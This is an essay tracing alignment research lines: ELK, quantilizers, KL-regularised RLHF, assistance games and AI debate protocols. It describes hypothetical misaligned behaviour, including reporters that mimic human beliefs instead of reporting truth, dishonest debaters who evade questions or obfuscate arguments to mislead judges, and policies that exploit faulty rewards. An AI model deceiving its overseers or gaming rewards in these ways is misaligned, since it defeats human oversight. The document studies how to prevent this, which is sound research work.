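ARC had suspected in 2022 that solving ELK would require looking inside the model. The success of these simpler techniques does not refute this suspicion, because they were tested on an easier problem, in which the researchers chose the secrets and can recognise a correct guess. In ARC's vault example, nobody can check the answer, and the danger is a reporter that has learned to repeat human beliefs rather than a model that has learned to withhold what it knows. These studies share a name and a broad aim with the 2021 report, but they can be designed and interpreted without any of its counterexamples.

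The same limitation affects *MechELK* (2026), which locates features that seem to carry knowledge, tests whether they affect the model's output, and then strengthens them. The paper claims to identify hidden knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where the model's answer is wrong or evasive, but calculating that figure requires knowing the right answers beforehand.

### What a list of counterexamples is worth

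The first argument for calling the Alignment Research Center's list cumulative is that it is general. Each counterexample rules out a class of strategies, and the center's staff combined the counterexamples into one list of conditions that a new strategy must meet all at once. Cryptographers work in much the same way, since the designer of a new cipher has to show that it resists the attacks that broke older ones, even without having met the people who found them. The list also saves work, because a researcher can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to train one model. Contest entrants plainly used the list, as the rules required it and the better entries repaired weaknesses that earlier ones had exposed.

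A cipher's designer, however, can run an attack to see whether it works, while nobody has run most of ARC's counterexamples. They describe predictors that might exist, and ARC said that such situations may or may not come up in practice. If they never do, the list of counterexamples has turned people away from strategies that would have worked. The list also doesn't show how close researchers are to a solution. A proof that no strategy can succeed would be a lasting result, as Löb's theorem was for self-trusting agents, but even after 50 strategies have failed, an easy one may remain. Counterexamples stated in terms of Bayes nets are also hard to apply to language models. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, says that ELK made sense philosophically but was hard to translate into concrete experiments.

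The objection about practice applies less to the distinction between the two reporters than to the rest of the list. Farquhar's experiments produced a probe that tracked somebody's opinion instead of the truth, so at least one thing similar to the human simulator has occurred in practice. The more elaborate cases, such as the robber who rigs the camera in advance, have no such experimental support, and there is little sign that anyone outside ARC has used them since the contest.

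*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) shows what researchers could miss because of this neglect. It takes the two reporters from the 2021 report and trains a language model under several levels of oversight, from weak to strong. The model is told which level applies, in the hope that at deployment it will behave as if an ideal evaluator were checking. Some contest entrants had suggested labelling data by the quality of the overseer and extrapolating to a better one. ARC objected that a model could learn how the labels depend on the overseer within the range it has seen, but behave badly when conditioned on an overseer who could never have produced any of the data. The objection does not show that the new method fails on current models, but it suggests that the most informative experiment would be to hold back the best level of oversight during training and check whether the model's answers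 match it.

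## Restart, continuation and rediscovery

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* is based on an idea that some entrants submitted to ARC's contest in 2022. The idea may have come from the contest or been developed independently, and the similarity alone isn't enough to tell which.

Later work on an old problem can be a continuation, a restart or a rediscovery. A continuation takes up the earlier problem, results and open obstacles, and depends on them. A restart returns to an old problem or idea after a break but makes little use of the earlier findings. A rediscovery arrives at an earlier idea without drawing on it. People who restart a line usually know that it existed, whereas rediscoverers do not, or learn of it too late for it to affect their work.

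### Six tests of descent

Six tests help to tell these cases apart:

- whether the same people did both pieces of work
- whether both address the same problem
- whether both use the same mechanism to solve it
- whether the later work uses earlier results as inputs
- whether the later work takes up obstacles that the earlier work left open
- how long the break between them lasted

Only two of the tests give direct evidence that later work depends on earlier work: whether it uses the earlier results, and whether it responds to the earlier obstacles. If a proof needs an old lemma, or somebody designs an experiment because an older one failed in a particular way, the later work would be different without the earlier. The other tests give indirect evidence. A researcher can return to a topic after five years and use nothing she once proved. A shared name is weaker evidence still, as the ELK experiments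 with secret-keeping language models illustrate. A long break suggests a restart or a rediscovery, though citation analysts have also found "sleeping beauties", papers that attract attention only after years of neglect.

Suppose that a paper from 1998 proves a lemma about railway timetables and states that the lemma does not cover delayed trains. Nobody cites it. In 2026 two teams publish the same theorem, which does cover delays. One team found the old paper, built its proof on the lemma and finished in four months. The other had never heard of the paper and needed ten. Neither team includes the old paper's author, both work on the same problem with the same method as the paper, and the break is 28 years for both, so none of these criteria distinguishes the teams. The first team continued the line because it used the paper's lemma and set out to remove the limitation, while the second rediscovered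 the lemma on its way and spent six extra months.

Both papers give readers the same theorem, and the independent proof has some value as a check. But only the first paper, which builds on the old work, is evidence that the field builds on its past. If the first team had read the old paper and then proved everything in its own way, it would have restarted the line, not continued it. Citations can mislead, since the second team may add one when a referee points out the old paper. Comparing the proofs is safer. If the old and new proofs share an unnecessary assumption, the new one probably derives from the old, just as a shared copying error links two manuscripts.

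The rediscovery of Gregor Mendel's work on heredity came to look less independent over time. In 1866 Mendel published his experiments on crossing peas. In the second generation of one cross he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. He explained such ratios by supposing that each plant carries two factors for a trait and passes on one of them at random. Few botanists took notice. In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each published crosses with similar ratios, and each claimed to have worked independently of Mendel, though historians have doubts. De Vries left Mendel out of a first short report but credited him in a longer one. Correns's notes show that he had read Mendel's paper in 1896, though he may not have seen its importance until his own plants produced the same ratios.

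Researchers quickly built on Mendel's work after its rediscovery in 1900. William Bateson and others used Mendel's factors to predict the outcome of new crosses. Mendel's most puzzling failure had been that his hawkweed hybrids bred true instead of splitting into types. Within about a decade of the rediscovery, botanists explained this by finding that hawkweeds form most of their seeds without fertilisation. A rediscovery can therefore turn into a continuation within a few years, and the loss is then the delay, which in this case was 34 years.

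### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, introduced quantilizers in 2015 as a safer alternative to agents that maximise a faulty objective. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI system that is tasked with making money on the stock market and might crash it in the process because its objective doesn't mention crashes.

A quantilizer needs a base distribution D, such as the probabilities with which a trusted person would take each action, a utility function U, and a number q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by U, keeps the best ones until they make up a share q of D's probability, and draws one of them at random in proportion to D. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 10 per cent. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0 it picks the best action that the person has any chance of taking.

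Suppose each action a also has a cost c(a) ≥ 0 that U leaves out. The quantilizer keeps only a share q of D's probability, so it has to divide what is left by q to make the total 1 again. No action's probability Q(a) can therefore exceed D(a)/q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, also proves this for an action that straddles the threshold. The bound on the expected cost follows directly:

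E_Q[c] = Σₐ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σₐ D(a)·c(a) = (1/q) · E_D[c].

A 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as the person whose choices it samples from. If the person chooses among 1,000 plans with equal probability, and the one disastrous plan scores highest on U, a maximiser always picks the disaster, 1,000 times as often as the person. The 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the top 100 plans, so it picks the disaster 1% of the time, 10 times as often as the person. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee scores higher on U on average.

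The guarantee requires that the hidden part of the objective only ever makes things worse. Carey shows that if U can also underrate actions, plain imitation or plain maximisation may have a better guarantee. MIRI noted in 2015 that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a disaster requires two particular actions in a row and a 0.1-quantilizer chooses each one separately, each action can be 10 times as likely as under D, so the pair can be 100 times as likely.

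Other researchers worked on this obstacle. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and three colleagues, analyses quantilization for tasks with many steps and thanks Taylor for her comments. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalises the method to repeated decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games with faulty rewards. They beat ordinary reinforcement learners in all three because those learners exploited the faults, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one game.

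This work counts as a continuation under the tests of results and obstacles. It also shows how easy it is to see a break where there was none. The *Quantilization* topic page on LessWrong, a forum where many of these researchers write, lists posts from January 2016 and February 2019. Anyone who knew only those two posts would see a three-year gap, but Everitt's paper falls in the middle of it.

Carey also reports a rediscovery. In 2017 Nikhil Mishra, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch independently arrived at quantilization as a way to plan with a learned model of the world, where the errors are in the model's predictions. They did not analyse in much detail why the approach works, which Taylor's theorems would have explained.

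### What a KL penalty guarantees

Developers of language models restrain their systems with a different formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model π on a reward r that another network has learned from people's judgments. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model ρ, so the training aims to maximise

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖ρ), with KL(π‖ρ) = Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y)/ρ(y)).

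Here y is a response, β is the weight of the penalty, and KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Let

π*(y) = ρ(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*), and since a divergence is never negative, it is greatest when π = π*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as tilting the starting model towards responses with high reward. Like a quantilizer, this policy never produces anything to which its base assigns zero probability.

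The two methods differ in how much they can raise the probability of a bad action. A quantilizer multiplies it by at most 1/q, however high the faulty utility is. The KL-regularised policy multiplies it by e^(r/β)/Z, which depends on a reward that nobody fully trusts. Take the 1,000 plans again, with a reward of 10 for the disaster and 0 for everything else. If β = 1, the disaster has a weight of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 against 999 for the other plans together, so the policy chooses it 96 per cent of the time. If β = 5, the weight is only 7.4 and the probability is 0.7 per cent, which is safer than the 0.1-quantilizer. A developer who knew the highest possible reward could choose β to keep the disaster unlikely.

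A fixed cap on the divergence doesn't close the gap. A 0.1-quantilizer diverges from its base by at most log 10 ≈ 2.3, but another policy within that cap could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to one in five.

How much this matters in practice depends on how the errors in the reward are distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large ones are relatively common, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. The errors in the reward models they measured seemed to be light-tailed, and in that case weakening the penalty does make the policy more useful.

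The two methods coincide in one case, when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, as β shrinks towards 0, the best KL-regularised policy approaches the starting model restricted to its correct answers. If the starting model is right 10 per cent of the time, this limit is exactly a 0.1-quantilizer.

The commonly used method closest to a quantilizer is probably best-of-N sampling, in which a developer draws N responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* calls it almost as good. It has the same kind of bound, because a response can be chosen only if it is among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times its original probability. The expected harm from best-of-10 is therefore at most 10 times that of the starting model.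 According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), best-of-N also comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

### Whether the field got there by accident

One participant in an online discussion of abandoned ideas called the KL penalty a more elegant version of quantilization, and said the field had adopted it "entirely by accident". The participant said that developers added the penalty because generated text became incoherent without it, and that it happened to help with safety too.

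The published origins support part of this. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used a KL penalty to improve networks that generate melodies and molecules without letting them forget what they had learned from data. The penalty came from KL control, a branch of optimal control theory, and the paper cites work in that field from 2007, eight years before quantilizers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) then applied the penalty to a language model trained on human judgments, and credits Jaques's work as its source. The 2019 paper did rely on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

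Besides preserving coherence, the KL penalty was meant to guard against unreliable rewards. Jaques and her colleagues write that designers often cannot fully trust hand-crafted rewards. Ziegler and his colleagues wanted to keep the model from moving too far from the range where the learned reward is valid. Taylor had the same worry about utility functions. Two of Ziegler's co-authors, Amodei and Christiano, were already known for work on AI safety, so the protection was probably intentional. A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* likewise defends the penalty as a safeguard for cases where people can't give good feedback.

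The KL penalty developed separately from quantilizers. It addresses the same problem with a similar mechanism, but its results come from elsewhere. It neither continues nor restarts Taylor's line, and it is hard to call a rediscovery because KL control is the older idea. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) later connected the two lines, calling quantilization closely related and citing Taylor, Everitt and Carey. It shows that a KL penalty can fail when the starting model merely imitates trusted people. In unfamiliar situations, such an imitator can't rule out actions the people would never take, and an agent can exploit the small probabilities it gives those actions. The same objection applies to a quantilizer built on an imitator, because its bound compares it with the imitator rather than with the people. MIRI had already warned that everything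 depends on the choice of base distribution. The paper addresses that obstacle, but its main proof uses the theory of program length rather than any theorem about quantilizers.

One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* thinks the important part of Taylor's work was its proof, not its advice to stay close to a safe policy. The proof shows that a quantilizer is the best choice when one knows a safe policy and nothing about the costs except that they are not negative. If the commenter is right, developers got the familiar advice from control theory and have mostly not used the proof, which was the distinctive part.

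The participant who spoke of an accident also concluded that people who don't know why a safeguard works may drop it. That has partly happened. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook-length guide, describes the KL penalty as the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026. But *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, omits the penalty as unnecessary because such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. *DAPO* also replaces the learned reward with an automatic check of the final answer, which removes one reason for the penalty. *DAPO* therefore gives reasons for dropping the safeguard, but they don't cover other problems that a check of the final answer might miss.

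### Assistance games

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is an easier case for the tests. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues, treats alignment as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot does best by learning the person's goal from her actions, and it gains nothing by deceiving her, since its reward depends on her goal rather than her ratings. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

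Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was originally hard to compute. A planner can solve the game for both players at once, but at every step it must consider every way of assigning the person an action for each possible goal. With 4 actions and 20 goals, there are 4²⁰ such assignments, about a trillion. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the person knows her own goal to cut this work by an exponential factor. They also dropped the assumption that she acts with perfect rationality.

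Even so, earlier experiments had used fewer than 20 goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) raised the number to more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Its assistant helped build houses in a simplified version of the game Minecraft without knowing the plan. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, was nearly useless here. Most of the assistant's guesses were wrong early in training, so it learned to build little or nothing. *AssistanceZero* instead trained a network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, and searched over future moves to decide what to do. The results below are from tests with simulated players on houses absent from training.

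| | House completed (%) | Human building actions | Built by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated player alone | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| With the best PPO assistant | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

This is a continuation by nearly every test. Russell and Anca Dragan co-wrote the 2016, 2018 and 2025 papers, though that alone would prove little. The stronger evidence is that Laidlaw and his colleagues take the definition of the game from the older work, along with a theorem that lets them simplify the model of the human player. They also rely on a 2020 result by Rohin Shah and colleagues, which reduces the search for the best assistant to a single-agent problem once the human's behaviour is fixed. Earlier papers had already described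 the two obstacles they set out to overcome, intractable computation and unrealistic models of people. Small studies appeared throughout the intervening years, so there was hardly a break.

One remaining obstacle is that, in real life, people may want things the designers didn't think to include. The experiment doesn't test what an assistant does then, because every house a player could want in Minecraft is an arrangement of blocks that the assistant can represent.

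### The list of "approximately abandoned" ideas

The claim about accidental quantilization came from a discussion that began when a forum member asked which alignment ideas people had more or less abandoned, and named six: impact measures, safe optimisers such as quantilizers, market making, STEM AI, microscope AI and CIRL. Market making trains one AI system to predict what a person will eventually believe, while another supplies arguments. STEM AI would know science and engineering but little about people. With microscope AI, people would study a trained network to extract its knowledge instead of letting it act. When someone asked whether "abandoned" meant people were right to drop the ideas, the member answered that it only described what seemed to have happened.

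Several participants objected. One said that market making was no more abandoned than other methods of scalable oversight, such as debate, and that all of them are hard to get working. Another expected developers to return to microscope AI once their next training run looked dangerous, but that is a forecast of a restart, not evidence that work continues. A third considered language models that write code and formal proofs a continuation of microscope AI. This fails the test of mechanism, because people obtain those proofs by running the model. One participant thought CIRL was basically right but hard to protect against wrong assumptions about what people want, and agreed that researchers had largely abandoned it. The Minecraft experiments count against the claim that it was largely abandoned, but not against the participant's assessment of the idea itself.

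The list is a fair guide to which ideas had gone out of fashion, but a poor guide to which were strictly abandoned. Recent papers depend on AUP and on assistance games, so neither impact measures nor CIRL counts as abandoned. Quantilizers are closer to being abandoned, since most of the work that depends on them dates from before 2020. According to the list, market making had only a single post behind it, so it hardly counts as a research line.

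A participant in a separate discussion made almost the opposite complaint, that research groups were multiplying but had brought basically no new agendas. He counted ELK as a different form of the agenda Christiano had pursued five years earlier. The tests mostly support him, since Christiano worked on both and both address how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. The mechanism changed from helping the overseer to training an honest reporter because the older approach had not solved the problem of knowledge that even perfect AI assistants might fail to pass on to people.

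## Debate in theory, from the 2018 proposal to the 2025 protocol

Debate belongs to the approach that Christiano pursued before ELK, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. Most of the theory of debate comes from a handful of people. Geoffrey Irving, for example, co-wrote the 2018 proposal and the protocols of 2023 and 2025, and commented on the 2020 report that exposed the proposal's main weakness.

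### A game for training honest answers

People can train an AI system to do things they cannot do themselves, such as a backflip with a simulated robot, as long as they can recognise a good result. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for tasks where people cannot recognise a good result. A second system could help by pointing out flaws in the first system's answer. But its criticism may be wrong, so the first system needs a chance to reply, the second to answer that reply, and so on.

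In the debate game, two agents see a question, each give an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent wins exactly what the other loses. Developers train the agents by self-play, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaZero. The system plays against itself repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever wins. To save human time, another network can learn to predict the judge's decisions and replace the judge in most games. After training, users can take the system's answer without holding a debate.

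Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate before a judge where somebody should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The full case for either answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge follows only one path through it and hears nothing about beaches or the weather in Alaska. If both agents always choose their best reply, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

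The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues thought that experiments would have to determine whether this holds in any particular setting. They ran only a small experiment, in which two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw just six pixels of a handwritten digit. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

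### What a weak judge can decide

Irving and his co-authors also replaced the human judge with an algorithm to find out how much a debate could achieve in principle. The algorithm H runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can answer the questions that computer scientists call P. If an agent may propose a solution x and H only has to check it, the range grows to NP, which includes many puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to verify. With one statement by Alice and one by Bob, the answer is yes if

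∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if Alice has a statement x that convinces H whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another choice to the chain. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE. These are the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short, because theorists already knew that every such question can take the form of a chain of alternating choices.

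Counting primes shows how a judge can rely on a calculation too long to check. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose Alice claims 26. She must also say how many of the 26 are below 50 and how many are above. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob picks a half where her count is wrong, and she splits that half in the same way. After at most seven rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. A dispute over the primes up to 2²⁰⁰ would take about 200 rounds.

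The judge's work is easy, but Bob has to know which half contains the false count. The fastest counting method cited in the 2018 paper would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for that range, more than any computer could perform. The theorem covers such cases because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and his colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect trained networks to answer every question in PSPACE. They concluded only that a weak judge need not limit what a strong system can learn.

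### Physics arguments between people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested the game with people in every role. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short but confusing physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One expert defended the right answer honestly, another defended a worse one by any means, and a judge who knew less physics had to choose. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, even very able and motivated judges who spent about an hour were not reliable.

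Dishonest debaters often won by evasion. In one debate, a debater avoided saying what would happen if the density of an iceberg varied by pretending not to understand the question and asking another one. The researchers therefore divided debates into rounds, each about one disputed claim from the round before, and let the final round decide the winner. But arguments were limited to 250 characters, so a dishonest debater could make a vague statement and later give it whichever meaning was convenient.

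The researchers addressed this problem with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot reinterpret the statement to fit what came later, and the questioner can show the judge any contradiction. Software debaters are easy to copy. For human debaters, they proposed that a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead. In theory, cross-examination also extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose answers have exponentially long proofs.

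Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a report published in 2020, list further faults and repairs.

| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater evades questions | Each round narrows to one disputed claim |
| True claims add up to a misleading argument | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| A vague statement changes its meaning later | Cross-examination of a saved copy |
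| A debater raises the same question endlessly | Choosing the next topic costs part of the score |
| Overconfident claims win too often | Scores depend on the accuracy of stated probabilities |

The last fault arises because some claims are uncertain. Suppose the honest probability of a claim is 98 per cent and the dishonest debater states 99.99 per cent. If the debater whose probability was closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. The repair is to compare the logarithms of the probabilities that each debater gave to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then gains 0.02 each time the claim is true and loses 5.3 each time it is false. Over 100 such claims, the gains total about 2 and the losses about 10.6, so exaggerating leaves the dishonest debater worse off.

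### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

These repairs did not solve a problem that the team had begun to describe in its account of the 2019 debates. Under the rules, an argument counted as sound if the opposing debater could not show a flaw in it. This is unfair when the argument is too large for either debater to check in full. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the mistake in the argument is. The honest debater can only insist that some step must be wrong.

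Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a large published number that nobody is known to have factored. The question is whether it has prime factors other than itself. The honest debater shows that a standard test finds the number composite, and defends a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which, they could factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can then claim that the proof likewise contains a mistake in some unknown place.

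They warned that this example would probably not defeat debate itself. The honest debater might convince the judge that mistakes in the proof would be much easier to find than factors of RSA-2048, so failing to find a flaw is evidence for the proof but not for the other argument. The physics debates worried them more because, as far as they could tell, arguments of this kind were possible on every physics question they were studying. They saw no obvious way to distinguish these arguments from honest ones, which can also be long and depend on many steps.

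Checking a few steps doesn't help much. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. A judge who can check nearly every step has little need for a debate.

The problem is most serious where experts know something through experience. A physicist may be justifiably confident of an answer because the same approach has always worked on such problems. To persuade a layperson, she has to replace that experience with a long chain of elementary steps, and her intuition may no longer tell her which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with realistic computing power can establish far less than PSPACE or NEXP. In their analogy, polynomial-time debaters can be trusted only on questions in MA, which are those for which someone can write out a polynomial-length argument that a judge can check, using random choices if necessary.

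Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play might require an impossible amount of computation. Barnes and Christiano claimed a new observation, that dishonest people could often create such a situation in ordinary language. Their negative result came from testing the 2018 game, and they could recognise it as a separate problem because they had already fixed the simpler faults.

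OpenAI's human debates did not last long. Barnes and Christiano turned to ways of trusting what a model has learned from its data, which they thought they could investigate better through theory or machine-learning experiments than through human debates. In April 2021 Barnes told Filan, the host of AXRP, that she no longer worked on debate and that Christiano was starting his own research organisation (the Alignment Research Center).

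### Writing out the whole argument

By 2023 Irving was at Google DeepMind, where he returned to the theory with two colleagues. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024; first version November 2023) removed the assumption of unlimited computing power for the honest debater only. If a system needs T steps to solve a problem, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T · log T to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however large T is.

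In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her computation, Bob names one step that he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice has made a mistake, an honest Bob can locate it by doing the computation himself and finding the first step where the two records differ. Alice can't hide a flaw in an unexplored part of the argument, because she had to write out all of it. For a 1,000-page contract, a person might need to read only a few disputed sentences.

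Cross-examination lets the judge ask for one part of Alice's record without reading the rest, an idea Brown-Cohen and his co-authors credit to the 2020 work. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also allow human judgements to vary. In their example, Alice reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and predicts that 75 per cent of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, several people look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

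This version also requires that a change in the probabilities of individual judgements must change the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. The number of judgements needed grows with K². An average over many answers meets this condition with a small K, but whether the number of yes answers is odd or even does not, because changing a single answer reverses the result.

The method still requires an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end. Barnes and Christiano thought debate was limited to this same class of problems, MA. A reader of their report had even suggested that both debaters first write out their full arguments and then quote from them. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite the report, but it is unclear whether they knew of this exchange. They added exact protocols,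 proofs, bounds on the honest debater's effort and a treatment of varying judgements.

They didn't claim to have solved obfuscated arguments in the original, branching kind of debate. In their conclusion they asked whether some protocol could keep the honest debater's work manageable without requiring a complete, human-checkable argument. They took up that question in their next paper.

### The prover and the estimator

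In the 2018 game, Bob had to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give him an easier task. He only estimates how likely each of her claims is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. As Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain in a simplified account, each round has four steps:

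1. Alice divides the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob states a probability for each subclaim.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and alleges that Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim of the next round.

The judge also compares Bob's earlier estimate for the current claim with the estimate implied by his answers on its subclaims. Alice gains points if the two are inconsistent in the direction she predicted and loses points if they are inconsistent in the other direction. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly. Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's.

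Suppose Alice argues for a false conclusion in ten steps. Exactly one step is wrong, but neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can tell which. Bob assigns the conclusion a probability of zero and each step a probability of 90 per cent, which is consistent if exactly one step is false. Alice then has to bet against one of his estimates. If she bets that 90 per cent is too low for a step, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The opposite bet also averages zero, so Bob breaks even on average without finding the flaw.

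Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for their protocol. In July 2026 they corrected an error in the first version's main theorem. The corrected theorem uses d, the number of levels of subclaims, and ρ, a measure of how sensitive the argument is. An honest Alice with a suitable argument can expect a score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does. If Alice is right only a fraction p of the time, Bob has a strategy that holds her average score to about p/ρᵈ⁺¹. Bob can therefore hold an Alice who is right nine times in ten to about nine-tenths of the score she could expect from honesty, so training should favour honesty.

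The guarantee against dishonest provers has limits. Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice if each round has few subclaims, but the bound on his effort contains the factor 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is 64 for two and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs a suitable Bob, but the construction requires the correct answers, so nobody could carry it out on a hard question. Training would have to find him another way. The guarantee also applies only to average scores, so the judge can still be wrong in individual debates. Irving wrote in the discussion of the post that Bob must know roughly what Alice knows, since a much stronger Alice could exploit flaws that Bob cannot find.

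### Why the honest prover needs stability

Unfortunately, a dishonest Bob can use the same strategy against a correct argument. Suppose Alice's ten steps and her conclusion are all correct. Bob can give the same estimates as before, no chance for the conclusion and 90 per cent for each step. These estimates are as consistent as before, and the estimate for each step is only 0.1 away from the truth. Alice can therefore catch Bob only in a small error, even though he is completely wrong about the conclusion.

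Stability limits this kind of evasion. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the estimates for its subclaims change the verdict on the main claim with probability at most ρ · ε. For the ten-step chain, ρ is 10. In an example from the paper, two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A dishonest Bob who wants to deny that majority has to lower his estimates that the favourable studies are right by an average of 25 percentage points, which gives Alice a larger error to expose.

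The rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so the round in which Alice catches Bob outweighs all her earlier losses. For an argument with five levels, getting a useful training signal takes on the order of ρ⁵ debates, which is 1,024 if ρ is 4 but 100,000 if ρ is 10. With ten subclaims per round, picking steps at random would also take about 100,000 debates. The protocol therefore helps little with a mathematical proof, where every step must hold, but helps a lot with conclusions supported by plenty of separate evidence.

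Alice can make an argument stable by taking a majority vote over many pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and co-authors stress that the pieces must be independent and that the protocol doesn't check this. If 50 studies all used the same faulty instrument, their agreement would prove little. Stability is otherwise needed only for usefulness, because without it an honest prover may fail to earn a reward, but a dishonest one still can't profit. When an argument relies on voting, however, safety also depends on the evidence being independent.

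### Barnes's objection

Replying to the 2025 post, Barnes said the technical work had really impressed her, and she considered it a big accomplishment to have formalised the problem well enough to prove something meaningful. But she did not think the result should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide questions into parts. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading.

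Irving agreed with Barnes. He hoped for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to expose obfuscated arguments, because he thought later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, whom the paper thanks for comments, asked Barnes why the protocol had not changed her mind. He expected it to change the minds of most people familiar with the problem, since dishonest provers could no longer benefit from obfuscation. Barnes answered that the protocol does not solve the examples in the original report. She had never doubted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but she had always seen the problem as telling those arguments apart from honest ones that look the same.

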